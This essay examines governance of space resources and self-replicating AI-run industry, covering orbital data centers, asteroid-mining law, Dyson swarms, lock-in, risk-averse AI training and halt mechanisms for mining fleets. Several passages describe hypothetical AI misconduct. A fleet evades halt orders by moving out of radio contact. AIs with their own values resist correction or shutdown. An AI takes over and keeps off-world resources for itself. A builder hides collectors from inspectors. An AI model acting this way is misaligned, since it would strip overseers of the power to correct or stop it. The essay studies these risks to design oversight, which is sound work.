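SpaceX's launch approvals currently restrict it more than its satellite license does. Parrack and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), report that the FAA's site approvals allow 145 Starship launches a year, or 21,750 tons a year at 150 tons per launch. If each satellite weighed one ton and lasted five years, the constellation could not exceed about 109,000 satellites, enough for the 2035 deadline but far short of the next one. But the cap is not permanent. Two executive orders from 2025 direct agencies to speed up or remove environmental reviews, and Parrack and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that the limit will not constrain the industry.

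Several other groups have similar plans. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would put its AI chips on tight clusters of satellites linked by laser. Blue Origin is still waiting for the FCC to rule on its application. The Chinese Three-Body Computing Constellation already has 12 satellites in operation, which have run one of Alibaba's AI models. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* reports that SpaceX expects its first deployments as early as 2028, according to the filing for its stock market listing.

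Whether these projects become large depends mostly on launch prices, now about $1,500 per kilogram. In Forethought's model, orbital data centers match the cost of those on Earth at around $100 per kilogram, which would require SpaceX to fly each Starship about ten times. At that price, a gigawatt of computing costs $35 billion over five years in orbit and $37.6 billion on Earth with a grid connection. Cooling accounts for only 2–5% of the total, though it is often cited as the fatal obstacle. Chip failures are a bigger problem because nobody can replace the dead chips, and about 38% of the original computing power would be gone after five years. The consultancy BCG, however, estimates that orbital data centers now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth and thinks they are unlikely to become competitive.

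Parrack and Moorhouse doubt that orbital computing will reach meaningful scale before 2030 because of the time needed to build and fly the rockets, as well as their price. In their slow scenario, about 1,100 launches in 2031 carry 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit, whereas forecasts for data centers on Earth put construction at perhaps 100 gigawatts by 2030. In their fast scenario, orbital computing reaches up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. When they wrote in May, SpaceX had not recovered a Starship upper stage. By the time of the FCC's approval, it had caught one with the mechanical arms at its launch tower, although the booster had exploded a day earlier.

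Their forecast also assumes no transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. So it gives little reassurance about a future with transformative AI, which is the case that matters most here. If AI sets off an industrial explosion, the rules for orbital data centers could govern a much larger industry within a few years of being adopted.

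### From a few kilograms to a whole asteroid

People have taken very little from space so far. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back about 120 grams from the asteroid Bennu, which weighs some 73 million tons. In 2020, NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from several companies, one of which asked for one dollar. It did so partly to establish that a company can sell what it collects.

According to the precedent argument, such transactions will set the rule for everything larger. The 2015 Act offers some support, since it sets no limit on how much a company may sell. But the Act is subject to the Outer Space Treaty, under which scale makes a legal difference. Lawyers who defend space mining often compare it to fishing on the high seas, which nobody owns, though a crew owns its catch. A company that processed an entire asteroid would be taking the sea along with the fish. Other states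 would have no celestial body left there to access freely, and it is hard to see what the treaty's ban on appropriation "by any other means" could cover if not this. The company's best reply might be that the treaty does not define a celestial body, and that a rock small enough for people to move should not count as one.

States that tolerate a small sale have not accepted the larger claim either, because they had no reason to fight over a dollar's worth of dust. They might object strongly once real wealth was at stake. The difficulty is that exponential growth would give them little time to do so. If a company's total take from one asteroid keeps doubling, it uses nearly all of it in the last few doublings:

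| Share of the asteroid already mined | Time until it is gone, doubling every 8 months | Time until it is gone, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.7 years | 10 months |
| 0.8% | 4.7 years | 7 months |
| 12.5% | 2 years | 3 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 1 month |

The UN working group has about six years to recommend non-binding principles. If negotiations took that long and the amount mined doubled every eight months, governments that wanted to finish before the whole asteroid was mined would have to start when the company had mined roughly a five-hundredth of it.

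American law grants rights only to space material that someone has already obtained, so a later limit on mining could be imposed without taking away anyone's ore. Investors who had bought machines expecting to keep mining would presumably resist, but they would not have title to what they had not yet mined.

### Surrounding the Sun

Stone has claimed that building a Dyson swarm is legal today. For the early stages he is probably right. Satellites have run on sunlight since 1958 without anyone claiming to own it, and no treaty limits how many solar collectors a country may operate. Under Article VIII, launching an object into space does not change who owns it. (Collectors made in open space from mined metal are a less certain case, because the article mentions only objects that someone has launched, landed or built on a celestial body.)

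A complete swarm would be harder to defend legally, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars states from appropriating outer space itself as well as the bodies in it. In 1976, eight countries on the equator claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory, and other governments rejected the claim, largely because an orbit is part of outer space. If a state cannot own part of one orbit around Earth, it can hardly acquire every useful orbit around the Sun by filling them. A complete swarm would also be hard to reconcile with the treaty's requirements to use space "on a basis of equality" and with due regard for others, who might want sunlight too. Shading Earth might be surprisingly hard to challenge, because Article IX protects Earth's environment only against harmful changes caused by bringing in extraterrestrial matter.

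The legal objection grows stronger as the swarm approaches completion, but that may be too late to matter. An owner that caught 0.1% of the Sun's light would leave 99.9% for everyone else. It could plausibly deny having appropriated anything, and a court could reasonably find that it had excluded nobody. But the owner would already control billions of times as much energy as humanity uses now, so nobody would be strong enough to enforce a ruling against it.

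### What happened to the rules for the deep seabed

The law of the deep seabed shows how rules can fare when diplomats write them before an industry exists. In 1970, the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind, when companies expected to start mining its metal-rich nodules soon. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority to license the mines. The convention limited production and could require miners to share their technology. A company from an industrial country also had to propose a site big enough for two mines, so that the Authority could reserve half of it for developing countries or its own operations.

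The United States and several other industrial countries refused to join on those terms. In 1994, governments adopted a new agreement that removed the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology but kept the reserved areas. Most industrial countries then joined, though the United States never did. By 2025 the Authority had issued about 30 exploration contracts, but commercial mining had not begun.

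The case is therefore better evidence of how rules change when an industry is expected to grow than of how they change once it has grown. Before any mine opened, governments had dropped the terms that the countries with capital and technology rejected. They also had 12 years to renegotiate, because metal prices had fallen and nobody was in a hurry to mine. They would have less time if a space industry doubled every few months.

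A 1980 law that lets American companies mine the international seabed under American permits also survived. Congress meant it as a stopgap until a treaty took over, and for decades it produced almost no activity. Then, in April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the law, and within days an American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one, bypassing the International Seabed Authority. The 2015 Act on space resources could likewise go almost unused until someone has machines that can consume an asteroid, and then apply to them as Congress wrote it.

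## Values and instructions built into the first automated industry

Laws limit what the owner of a mining fleet may do with it, but the AI systems running the fleet will act on the aims their builders gave them. If those aims favor growth, civilization could expand through the solar system and beyond without anyone voting on it.

### Orders, values and competition

An ordinary business instruction to keep growing would be enough, as with the asteroid plants whose investors wanted growth. The instruction could last even if the owner were free to cancel it at any time, because an owner whose rivals are also growing would have a good reason never to cancel it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that people in power can keep society on one course indefinitely while remaining free to change it, and he considers this a central case of lock-in.

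AI systems might also have values of their own. A system trained to promote welfare might conclude that a galaxy full of happy minds is better than an empty one, while a system that cared most about preventing suffering might prefer the empty galaxy and obstruct settlement forever. An AI could even favor expansion without any view about space, because energy and materials help with almost any goal. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and MacAskill, adds that training probably strengthens this tendency, since many training tasks require AIs to acquire resources. AI systems may not end up with strong opinions about the galaxy, mainly because developers gain little from such opinions and would presumably try to remove them.

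Competition could lead to expansion even if most owners and AIs were indifferent to it. Suppose that 1% of space industry at first doubles every eight months, while the other 99% doubles every year because its owners spend more of the output on other things. The faster-growing part would make up half of the industry after about 13 years and 91% after 20.

This kind of selection requires variation, and machines that copy their software exactly don't vary much, so competition would act mostly on owners' choices. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, also suggests that AIs might be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals are. People who took time to reflect could then keep up, as Christiano suggested, by having AIs gather resources in the meantime, but they would still have to expand. The pressure to expand would be weaker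 if owners could easily defend what they already had, because those who grew slowly would then miss out only on unclaimed resources.

### How AI could make an aim last

Human institutions change partly because leaders die, successors disagree with them and staff refuse orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let institutions avoid all three and pursue almost any goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would choose to do it.

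An institution would first have to preserve its goal. A written rule leaves later readers to guess what its writers would have thought about new situations. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole mind, such as an AI that has discussed many difficult cases with the founders. Later generations could restart the original and ask it.

Digital error correction would keep the stored copy accurate. For example, if each copy of a bit had a 1% chance of flipping in a year, the institution could compare all its copies once a year and restore the majority value.

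| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong about a given bit after one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 11 | about 1 in 2.3 billion |
| 31 | about 1 in 4 × 10²³ |

With 31 copies, an institution could store ten trillion bits for a million years with about a 1 in 40,000 chance of even one uncorrected error. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so it does not account for a hacker or a design flaw that affects them all.

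A more serious objection is that nobody can yet reliably give an AI the goal they intend, and perfect copying would preserve any mistake in that goal. Finnveden and colleagues reply that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this problem. They argue that human-level AI would be enough, and that a dominant institution without competitors could check its systems slowly and at great expense. But a company racing for asteroids would have competitors, so the first space industry may be more likely to preserve a careless goal than a well-considered one.

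The institution would also have to keep its AIs loyal as they learned. An AI that runs mines for decades has to absorb new facts, and these might gradually change how it interprets its goal. The institution could reset its systems often, have fresh copies of the original supervise the experienced ones, and put important decisions to many copies that had heard the arguments in different orders. It would still be hard to tell drift from a sensible response to new information. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this step than about the others. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. A very cautious institution could forbid philosophical inquiry that might change its views. Crude goals probably need less protection, since "refine as much metal as possible" leaves less to interpret than "preserve democracy".

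Finally, the institution would need to enforce its will without relying on people who might refuse. AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, and could watch everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues assume here that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which no mining company has. MacAskill relaxes this assumption. He suggests that a single country could use AI to entrench a constitution at home, and that two countries could agree to have all their military and police AIs enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify how the other's AIs worked.

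He also argues that brief control could become permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or more than 10,000 years. If its risk of failure instead starts at 10% and halves at each stage, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%. But the argument depends on these odds, and many past governments expected to last and did not.

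Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, calls lock-in one of the weakest points of his case in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He describes his own main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". The doubts matter most for claims about millions of years. An order to grow would settle the matter if it lasted until nobody could stop the machines that carried it out, and a Dyson swarm that doubled every eight months would be complete in under 40 years. Ordinary backups and a stubborn owner might be enough for that. (The proposed nightwatchman, an AI on every interstellar probe that would enforce a few universal rules, would need the more demanding kind of durability.)

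### AI that accepts correction and AI that has good values

An AI is corrigible if it lets certain people intervene and change what it does. *How to make the future better* gives the example of an AI that wants to achieve its goal only if its user approves of how it does so. MacAskill contrasts corrigibility with value-alignment, in which the AI itself wants to do good, and with control, in which other systems stop the AI from doing harm even if it tries.

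A corrigible AI would keep open the option to wait only if someone with the power to correct it wanted to wait. The table compares four designs for the AI that runs a mining fleet.

| Design | Its owner orders a halt | Its owner orders it to break an agreed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correction from its owner only | Stops | Breaks the limit |
| Also accepts correction from a public authority | Stops | Stops if the authority steps in |
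| Values expansion and resists correction | May keep going | Probably breaks the limit |
| Values waiting and resists correction | Stops | May refuse |

An AI with good values could refuse a reckless order that a purely obedient system would carry out. But its values might be slightly wrong, or right by standards that people later reject. An AI that values waiting might keep preventing space settlement even after people had endorsed it following a long reflection.

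MacAskill's preferred kind of value-alignment, in which AIs are uncertain about morality and motivated to do whatever is actually good, would reduce this danger. An AI with a slightly mistaken method of moral reasoning might correct its mistake, whereas an AI with a slightly mistaken moral view would more likely try to preserve that view. The AIs he prefers might well support a long reflection, but he thinks companies want predictable products that avoid controversy and so are unlikely to build them. He also accepts that an AI that follows its own moral reasoning may be harder to correct.

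Good values could still help if correction failed. MacAskill imagines an AI that takes over without violence because it cares somewhat about humanity. It leaves people a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth and keeps the resources outside the solar system for itself. That would be far better than extinction, but people would no longer have any say in whether to settle the stars.

For machines that replicate in space, the case for corrigibility is stronger than the case for good values, as long as someone besides the owner can also intervene. People can restart a fleet they halted by mistake, but they may be unable to undo the growth of one that will not stop. Good values matter more in the AIs that advise owners and governments, because those people will decide whether to order a halt. MacAskill hopes that such advisers would push back against narrow self-interest, much as a president's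 advisers should.

### What developers' rules cover

Developers currently lean toward making AI that obeys within limits, an approach Thornley and MacAskill loosely describe as "constrained instruction-following". Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude must not help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, and should consider how reversible a concentration of power would be. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars the company's models from accumulating resources as an end in itself.

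These rules would apply awkwardly to an asteroid that nobody owns. A company that mined it under the American law of 2015 would be acting legally and might harm no one for years, so an AI could reasonably judge the work legitimate. The rule against gathering resources for their own sake would not forbid the work either, because the AI would be gathering them at its owner's request. The accumulated resources might become dangerous only after many tasks that were each acceptable.

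Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, summarized by Forethought, argues that choices about when AIs refuse instructions will affect who ends up with power. A developer could make such a choice about space expansion now, for example by requiring its models to seek outside approval before helping build machinery that copies itself without limit.

### Whether risk-averse AIs would grab less

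Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. They are mainly worried about an AI that has acquired goals its developers did not intend and is considering a rebellion. As an ideal, they suggest that an AI with wealth of *w* dollars should have a utility of

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

Utility can't exceed 1 under this formula, and an AI with $394 already has a utility of 0.98. Suppose that a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning the universe and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would cooperate only for more than half the universe. The risk-averse AI would cooperate for a 51% chance at $394. That sum is worth about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year.

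Such an AI would have little reason to seize asteroids for itself. If it were sure of wages worth $800, it would have 99.97% of the utility it could ever get, so it would not accept even a 0.04% chance of losing those wages to gain all the resources of the solar system. Far from any inspector, though, its chance of failure might be lower than that. Thornley and MacAskill concede that their proposal would not restrain an AI almost certain to succeed, and expect it to be most useful for the less powerful AIs that come earlier.

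The proposal would do much less to restrain an AI's owner. The AI is risk-averse only about its own resources, so its owner can design its pay to make it take risks freely with the company's. Thornley and MacAskill compare this with hedge funds, which pay cautious traders to take more risk with the fund's money. They also argue that diminishing utility need not make an AI work less hard as it gets richer. A risk-averse AI could therefore run a mining fleet that claimed every asteroid it could reach, and do so more reliably than an AI that might rebel. The training would weaken an AI's own motive to expand, but not its owner's orders to expand or the competition between owners.

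Risk aversion might even make an AI harder to stop, because it could refuse orders that it expected to raise the risk of catastrophe. An AI that cared about human welfare might resist a halt if it thought that staying on one planet made extinction more likely, or resist a launch if it feared that settlers would create terrible suffering. Payment reduces the problem, since the AI could spend its wages on making a catastrophe less bad. If *p* is its chance of receiving and spending its pay even in a catastrophe, it will obey orders that multiply the risk by up to about

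1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

That is a factor of 2 if *p* is 50% and 10 if *p* is 90%. An order could multiply a tiny initial risk by far more than that. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of promoting welfare.

Nobody knows whether the training would work at high stakes, because developers can offer an AI real gambles worth a few dollars but cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously at low stakes and then testing it at astronomically high ones. Thornley and MacAskill say their initial experiments show that caution carries over substantially but imperfectly. But a model's answers about imaginary fortunes are weak evidence of what a more capable system would do with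 a real one. In *Risk Averse AIs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the proposal's authors said he was unsure whether anyone could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse.

### A mining fleet that could be stopped

Suppose a company sends self-replicating machines to the asteroid belt with the instruction "maximize the output of refined metal". Twenty years later, several governments want the fleet to stop growing while people decide what to do with the solar system. Whether the governments succeed depends largely on what other instructions the company gave the machines at the start.

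If the fleet were instructed only to maximize output, a halt would count as lost output, and the fleet would have a reason to avoid one, perhaps by moving machines out of radio contact or making itself indispensable to its customers. The instructions would have to put obeying a halt above output and also forbid the fleet from trying to keep the order from arriving. A better version might be "maximize output by methods that the listed authorities permit, and do nothing to influence or avoid their decision".

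The instructions would then have to specify those authorities. If only the company can order a halt, the governments need its cooperation, and it may have gone bankrupt or sold the fleet. If any one government can order a halt, it can use that power against a competitor. An agreed number of governments could share the authority, with a rule for replacing any that ceased to exist.

It should also be possible to stop the fleet from building more machines while the existing ones keep working. By the time a halt seemed necessary, cities might depend on the fleet for metal or power, and no government would want to shut it down completely. Stopping only its growth would be much less disruptive and easier to agree on.

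The machines also need a rule for when they receive no signal. The radio delay of about 10 to 35 minutes to the belt is no obstacle, but a machine with a damaged receiver might never get a message. The company could instead let each machine build only while it held a permit that the authorities renewed every month. If the renewals stopped, a fleet that doubled every month could at most double before it halted, and one that doubled every eight months would grow by about 9%. A five-year permit would let the slower fleet grow about 180-fold.

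Every new machine would have to carry the same rules, including machines that the fleet had designed for itself. A few exceptions could undo the halt:

| Share of machines that keep building | Time to regrow the whole fleet, doubling every 8 months | Time to regrow the whole fleet, doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.6 years | 10 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 13 years | 20 months |
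| 1 in 1 billion | 20 years | 2.5 years |

The authorities would therefore need to find and remove the machines that had not obeyed, possibly with help from those that had. They could also order short practice halts while the fleet was small, when a failure would be easy to fix.

The methods that could preserve an order to grow would work just as well for an order to stop when told. The company could store the original rules in many places and have unaltered copies of the first AI check each new design against them. This would cost little at the beginning, but the company might still refuse unless its rivals' fleets had to carry the same rules.

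## Proposed limits and expiry dates on the use of space resources

A mining company has little reason to accept halt orders that its competitors can ignore, so governments would need to set limits for everyone. MacAskill's *How to make the future better* lists several ways to do this, from outright bans to informal norms. He warns that many of his suggestions may be misguided, since nobody has examined them closely yet.

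### Caps on what anyone may take

A cap would forbid anyone from owning or using more than a set amount of a resource. MacAskill mentions limits on the number of objects in orbit and on the use of material and energy from farther out in the solar system. Countries could write a cap into a treaty, or the United States could impose one on its own companies and hope that other countries copied it. Acting alone would be faster, but the cap would not bind foreign companies.

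The effect of a cap depends on what it limits. Suppose no owner may use more than 1% of the material in the asteroid belt. A complete Dyson swarm made of iron film a thousandth of a millimeter thick would need only about a seventh of the belt (ignoring its struts), so 1% would be enough to catch 7% of the Sun's light. At one-third efficiency, this would give the owner nearly 500 billion times as much power as humanity uses now. A cap on power would restrain such an owner far better than a cap on mass. Lawmakers would also have to count subsidiaries together, because a company with self-replicating machines could easily divide its fleet among a thousand legal owners.

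A temporary cap would waste very little sunlight. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so a 20-year ban on collecting its energy in space would lose about one part in 250 million of what remains. The ban would mostly harm the people who live through it, who would go without power, metal and computing that they might badly want.

### How much growth a cap rules out

MacAskill estimates that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources in the near term would lower the ceiling on the industrial explosion by a factor of about a billion, because the Sun emits roughly that many times as much energy as Earth receives. A billion is about 2³⁰, so the agreement would rule out about 30 doublings. Industry on Earth could still double about 13 times before it used as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun.

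| Doubling time | From today's energy use to all the sunlight reaching Earth (13 doublings) | From there to the Sun's whole output (30 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 months | 6.5 years | 15 years |
| 8 months | 8.7 years | 20 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 30 years |
| 5 years | 65 years | 150 years |

The wait would last as long as governments kept the cap. The last column shows how long growth could continue after they lifted it, so if industry doubled every month, they would have only two and a half years to reverse a mistaken decision to lift the cap.

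The middle column suggests when owners would start to strongly resist the cap. While industry on Earth still has room to grow, they lose little by staying out of space. If the economy doubled every six months, a pace MacAskill calls highly destabilizing, that room would run out in less than seven years. Heat would lead owners to resist sooner, since five or six doublings would warm the planet by roughly a degree. If governments stopped growth on Earth at that point, the cap would rule out about 39 doublings rather than 30.

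### Approval before use, and shares for latecomers

Governments could instead require a company to get approval from several countries before it claimed or used space resources. This would let them respond to unforeseen technologies, whereas a fixed cap might soon prove far too high or too low. The main drawback would be bargaining, since every country whose consent counted could demand something in return. A unanimity rule would let one government block everything, but if only a few governments had to approve, a company could seek out the friendliest ones.

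An approval body could also make the mistake of considering one asteroid plant at a time. A permit for one factory that copies itself would cover about a thousand factories after ten doublings. The permit would therefore have to limit the size of the whole operation, and the company would need new approval before exceeding that limit.

Stone wants to influence policy earlier, because he expects the rules for a Dyson swarm to grow out of the rules for asteroid mining, space solar power and manufacturing in space. He wants these earlier rules to be cautious and inclusive, especially where they cover self-replicating machines. MacAskill similarly recommends norms for small uses of space resources that would still give good results at a very large scale. He also wants lawyers to clarify which private uses would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

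An inclusive rule could reserve part of the asteroid belt for latecomers, much as the International Seabed Authority reserves mining areas for developing countries. If governments reserved half of the belt, a leader would lose only its last doubling, which takes eight months in the Mercury model. If they reserved 90%, it would lose a little over three doublings, or about two years and three months. The leader would still give up a great deal of material, and it might take the reserve if nobody was strong enough to stop it.

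Sharing does not slow anyone down, however, so people who want time to reflect would need a limit on growth as well.

### Rules that start at a trigger

Companies may resist limits less if the limits do not apply yet. MacAskill suggests "if-then" agreements, which would take effect only after a specified event, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

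By the usual count, the space economy is already more than halfway to the threshold. Industry estimates put it at a little over $600 billion in 2024, or about 0.55% of that year's world output of about $110 trillion. Much of the $600 billion is spent on the ground, on things like television subscriptions and navigation equipment. The table uses rough figures to show how much the definition of the space economy matters.

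| What counts as the space economy | Annual size | Share of world output | Growth needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that depends on satellites, plus government space budgets | $600 billion | 0.55% | 1.8 times |
| Building and launching commercial satellites | $30 billion | 0.03% | about 37 times |
| Goods made in space from material mined there | almost nothing | almost 0% | too large to be meaningful |

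If the space economy, broadly defined, grows by 8% a year while world output grows by 5%, it will reach 1% of world output around 2045. At 15% a year, it would get there by 2031. Growth in orbital data centers alone could trigger the rules before anyone has mined an asteroid. In Parrack and Moorhouse's fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts of computing is in orbit by the end of 2030. At their estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt over five years, that would add about $700 billion a year to the space economy, enough to push it past 1%.

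A company whose machines on an asteroid only built more machines would have the opposite effect. It might sell nothing for years, so it would hardly appear in economic statistics while its fleet grew a thousandfold. The ratio of the space economy to Earth's could also fail to show an industrial explosion that happened in both places at once. If both economies doubled every year, the ratio would stay at 0.55%.

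A physical trigger would work better. Governments could activate the rules when power generation in space reached 180 gigawatts, which is 1% of humanity's present energy use. SpaceX's million satellites, at 100 kilowatts each, would supply a little over half of that, as would about 30 square kilometers of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. After the trigger, power in space would have to double between six and seven more times to equal humanity's present use. That would take about four and a half years if it doubled every eight months, but less than seven months if it doubled every month. The rules would therefore have to be ready before the trigger was reached, and someone would already have to be measuring the power.

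The start of an intelligence explosion is harder to identify. AI companies have the best evidence, and a company that expected the rules to hurt it would have a reason to deny that anything unusual was happening. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes an if-then rule for AI research that faces the same problem. The government would set thresholds for dangerous automation of research, and companies that crossed one would have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, argue that such a rule will be impossible without preparation now, and want the government to see more clearly how far companies have automated their research.

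They also say that any measure should impose little burden if the danger never appears and should not put more cautious countries at a disadvantage. A dormant limit on space industry easily meets the first condition, but it would meet the second only if the same trigger also activated the limit for less cautious countries.

### Laws that lapse unless renewed

MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. He thinks this suits questions that people do not yet know enough to decide well, including the use of space resources. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that rights based on expiring laws would become insecure, and that people would fight over the replacements.

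His objection applies to space, because an expiry date could start a race. If a ban on asteroid mining ended on a known day, companies could spend the years before it building machines on Earth, then launch them all at once. Governments could reduce this risk by also limiting how many machines companies stockpile, or by lifting the ban in stages. They could also let the ban end earlier if enough of them agreed on permanent rules, so that companies could not be sure of the date.

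A fixed expiry date may also be a poor measure of how much time people have had to think. If AI fits a century of change into ten years, a 20-year law could remain in force after the conditions it was written for have changed. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a set amount of computation. Suppose the limit is the amount that today's computers would do in 20 years. If total computing power doubles every year, the law expires after about four years. If it doubles every six months, the law expires after about two years and five months.

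Ending a ban after a set amount of computation would make sense if most of that computation went into working out what to do with space. But computers that steer mining robots or generate advertisements would count toward the total just as much as computers that help people reason about ethics. A company could even run useless calculations to end the ban sooner. Since a ban is supposed to give people time to think, it would be safer to require both a minimum number of years and a minimum amount of computation before it could lapse. The minimum number of years would give legislatures and voters some time to deliberate, however fast the computers were.

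### Intelsat's interim agreements

MacAskill's main example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global communications satellite network. In 1962, Congress passed a law to set up a commercial satellite system, and the United States wanted other countries to join quickly. The founding members signed interim agreements in August 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that the United States held 60.1% of the votes, although important decisions required larger majorities. In return for a quick agreement on favorable terms, the United States promised to negotiate definitive agreements later.

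Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Negotiations over the permanent terms began that year, and the definitive agreements, which ended the American majority, took effect in 1973. Intelsat later faced competition from domestic satellites, then regional ones and finally fiber-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

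Forethought calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for multilateral projects that build commercially and strategically important technology. MacAskill, who studied the case with Rose Hadshar, says the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Encouragingly, the United States also kept its promise to renegotiate, even though the first terms had suited it well.

But the United States needed its partners, because a global network is useful only if other countries build ground stations and send their calls through it. A walkout would have damaged the whole project. The owner of self-replicating machines on an asteroid might soon need no one else's help. Another difference is that Intelsat's members agreed to build something together, while countries that accepted a cap on space industry would be agreeing not to build. In that respect, a limit on arms may be a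 closer comparison than a telephone network.

The Soviet Union, the main rival power, also stayed out of Intelsat, and in 1971 it founded a competing organization, Intersputnik, with eight allied countries. Two satellite networks could operate side by side without much harm, but a cap on space resources would fail at its main purpose if it bound the United States and its allies while China mined freely.

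Intelsat's interim period lasted nine years, including four years of negotiation. The delay did not matter much because the interim terms stayed in force until the new ones were ready. A space industry that doubled every eight months would grow more than 11,000-fold in nine years. An interim cap on space industry would need a similar provision, or the country that most wanted to expand could stall the negotiations until the cap expired. But that provision would let a country that wanted no expansion keep the cap in place by stalling. A fixed maximum extension, perhaps of five years, would limit how much either country could gain by stalling.

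Other proposals apply the Intelsat model to AI. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill draws heavily on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argues that the first project to build AGI might grow into something like a world government, and recommends that a coalition of democracies run it under explicitly interim terms. If the project did become that powerful, its governing board would probably also decide who could mine asteroids, so an expiry date in its founding agreement might matter more than any clause in space law.

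### Whether rivals would keep to a limit

Someone who breaks a shared limit gets ahead while everyone else holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of this problem, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither cheated than that both did. MacAskill argues that restraint is a repeated version of the game, in which cooperation is much easier because each side can respond to what the other did last time. The United States could promise to limit the new power generation it builds each year and keep the promise. China could then do the same, since almost nobody wants explosive growth at very high speed.

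Numbers make his argument clearer. Suppose each country gets 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 point if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5 in the year before its rival responds. If *w* is the chance that the contest continues on the same terms for another year, permanent restraint is better than cheating when

3 ÷ (1 − *w*) > 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)

This holds whenever *w* is above 50%. Two governments that expect to deal with each other as equals for decades should therefore find it easy to cooperate.

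The model assumes that nobody can win outright by cheating once. In a fast industrial race, a country that cheated for a year might become too strong for its rival to punish, so there would be no next round. MacAskill acknowledges a similar danger in an intelligence explosion, where a country might break a commitment, hoping to leap ahead before its competitor found out, but he thinks spying would make the breach hard to hide.

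The doubling time determines how fast inspectors must work. The table assumes that two countries start with equal industries and that one begins growing in secret while the other stays at the limit.

| Doubling time | Cheater is 10% ahead after | Cheater is twice its rival's size after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8 months | 5 years |
| 8 months | 5 weeks | 8 months |
| 1 month | 4 days | 1 month |

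These periods have to cover the discovery, any argument over the evidence and the response. Governments could do all this in time at the slowest growth rate in the table. With monthly doubling, diplomats could not react in time, so governments would probably need automatic limits inside the machines, such as building permits that expire every month.

### Telling a mine from the start of a swarm

Stone gives a swarm builder who poses as an asteroid miner about a 20% chance of success. The builder could work on asteroids on the far side of the Sun, where the Sun's glare blocks the view from Earth. If someone noticed the solar collectors, the builder could leave them near an asteroid for years and claim they only powered the mine.

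Even a 20% chance of success could tempt a government, because at those odds an attempt is worth making when the prize is more than four times as large as the penalty for getting caught. The prize might be most of the Sun's energy, so governments could hardly threaten a large enough penalty and would do better to reduce the chance of success.

Telescopes away from Earth would make solar collectors much harder to hide. In many positions, a thin collector can hide by turning its edge toward Earth and still catch plenty of sunlight. This would no longer work with a second telescope elsewhere in the plane of the planets' orbits. A collector in that plane would have to lie flat within it to turn its edge toward both telescopes. Its edge would then also point at the Sun, so it would generate almost no power. Several telescopes spread around the Sun could also see the asteroids on the far side of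 the Sun from Earth.

Once inspectors had found the collectors, they would still need to know what the power was used for. They could compare the power with the amount of metal the company delivered, much as nuclear inspectors compare the amounts of material entering and leaving a plant. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a square kilometer of collectors with one-third efficiency supplies about 450 megawatts. If refining takes 80 million joules per kilogram, as in the Mercury model, that power could refine about 180,000 tons a year. A company that delivered only 20,000 tons might say that its refinery was inefficient or that it was stockpiling metal, so inspectors would need to visit the site. A new agreement could extend the Outer Space Treaty's visiting rights to collectors flying freely around the Sun.

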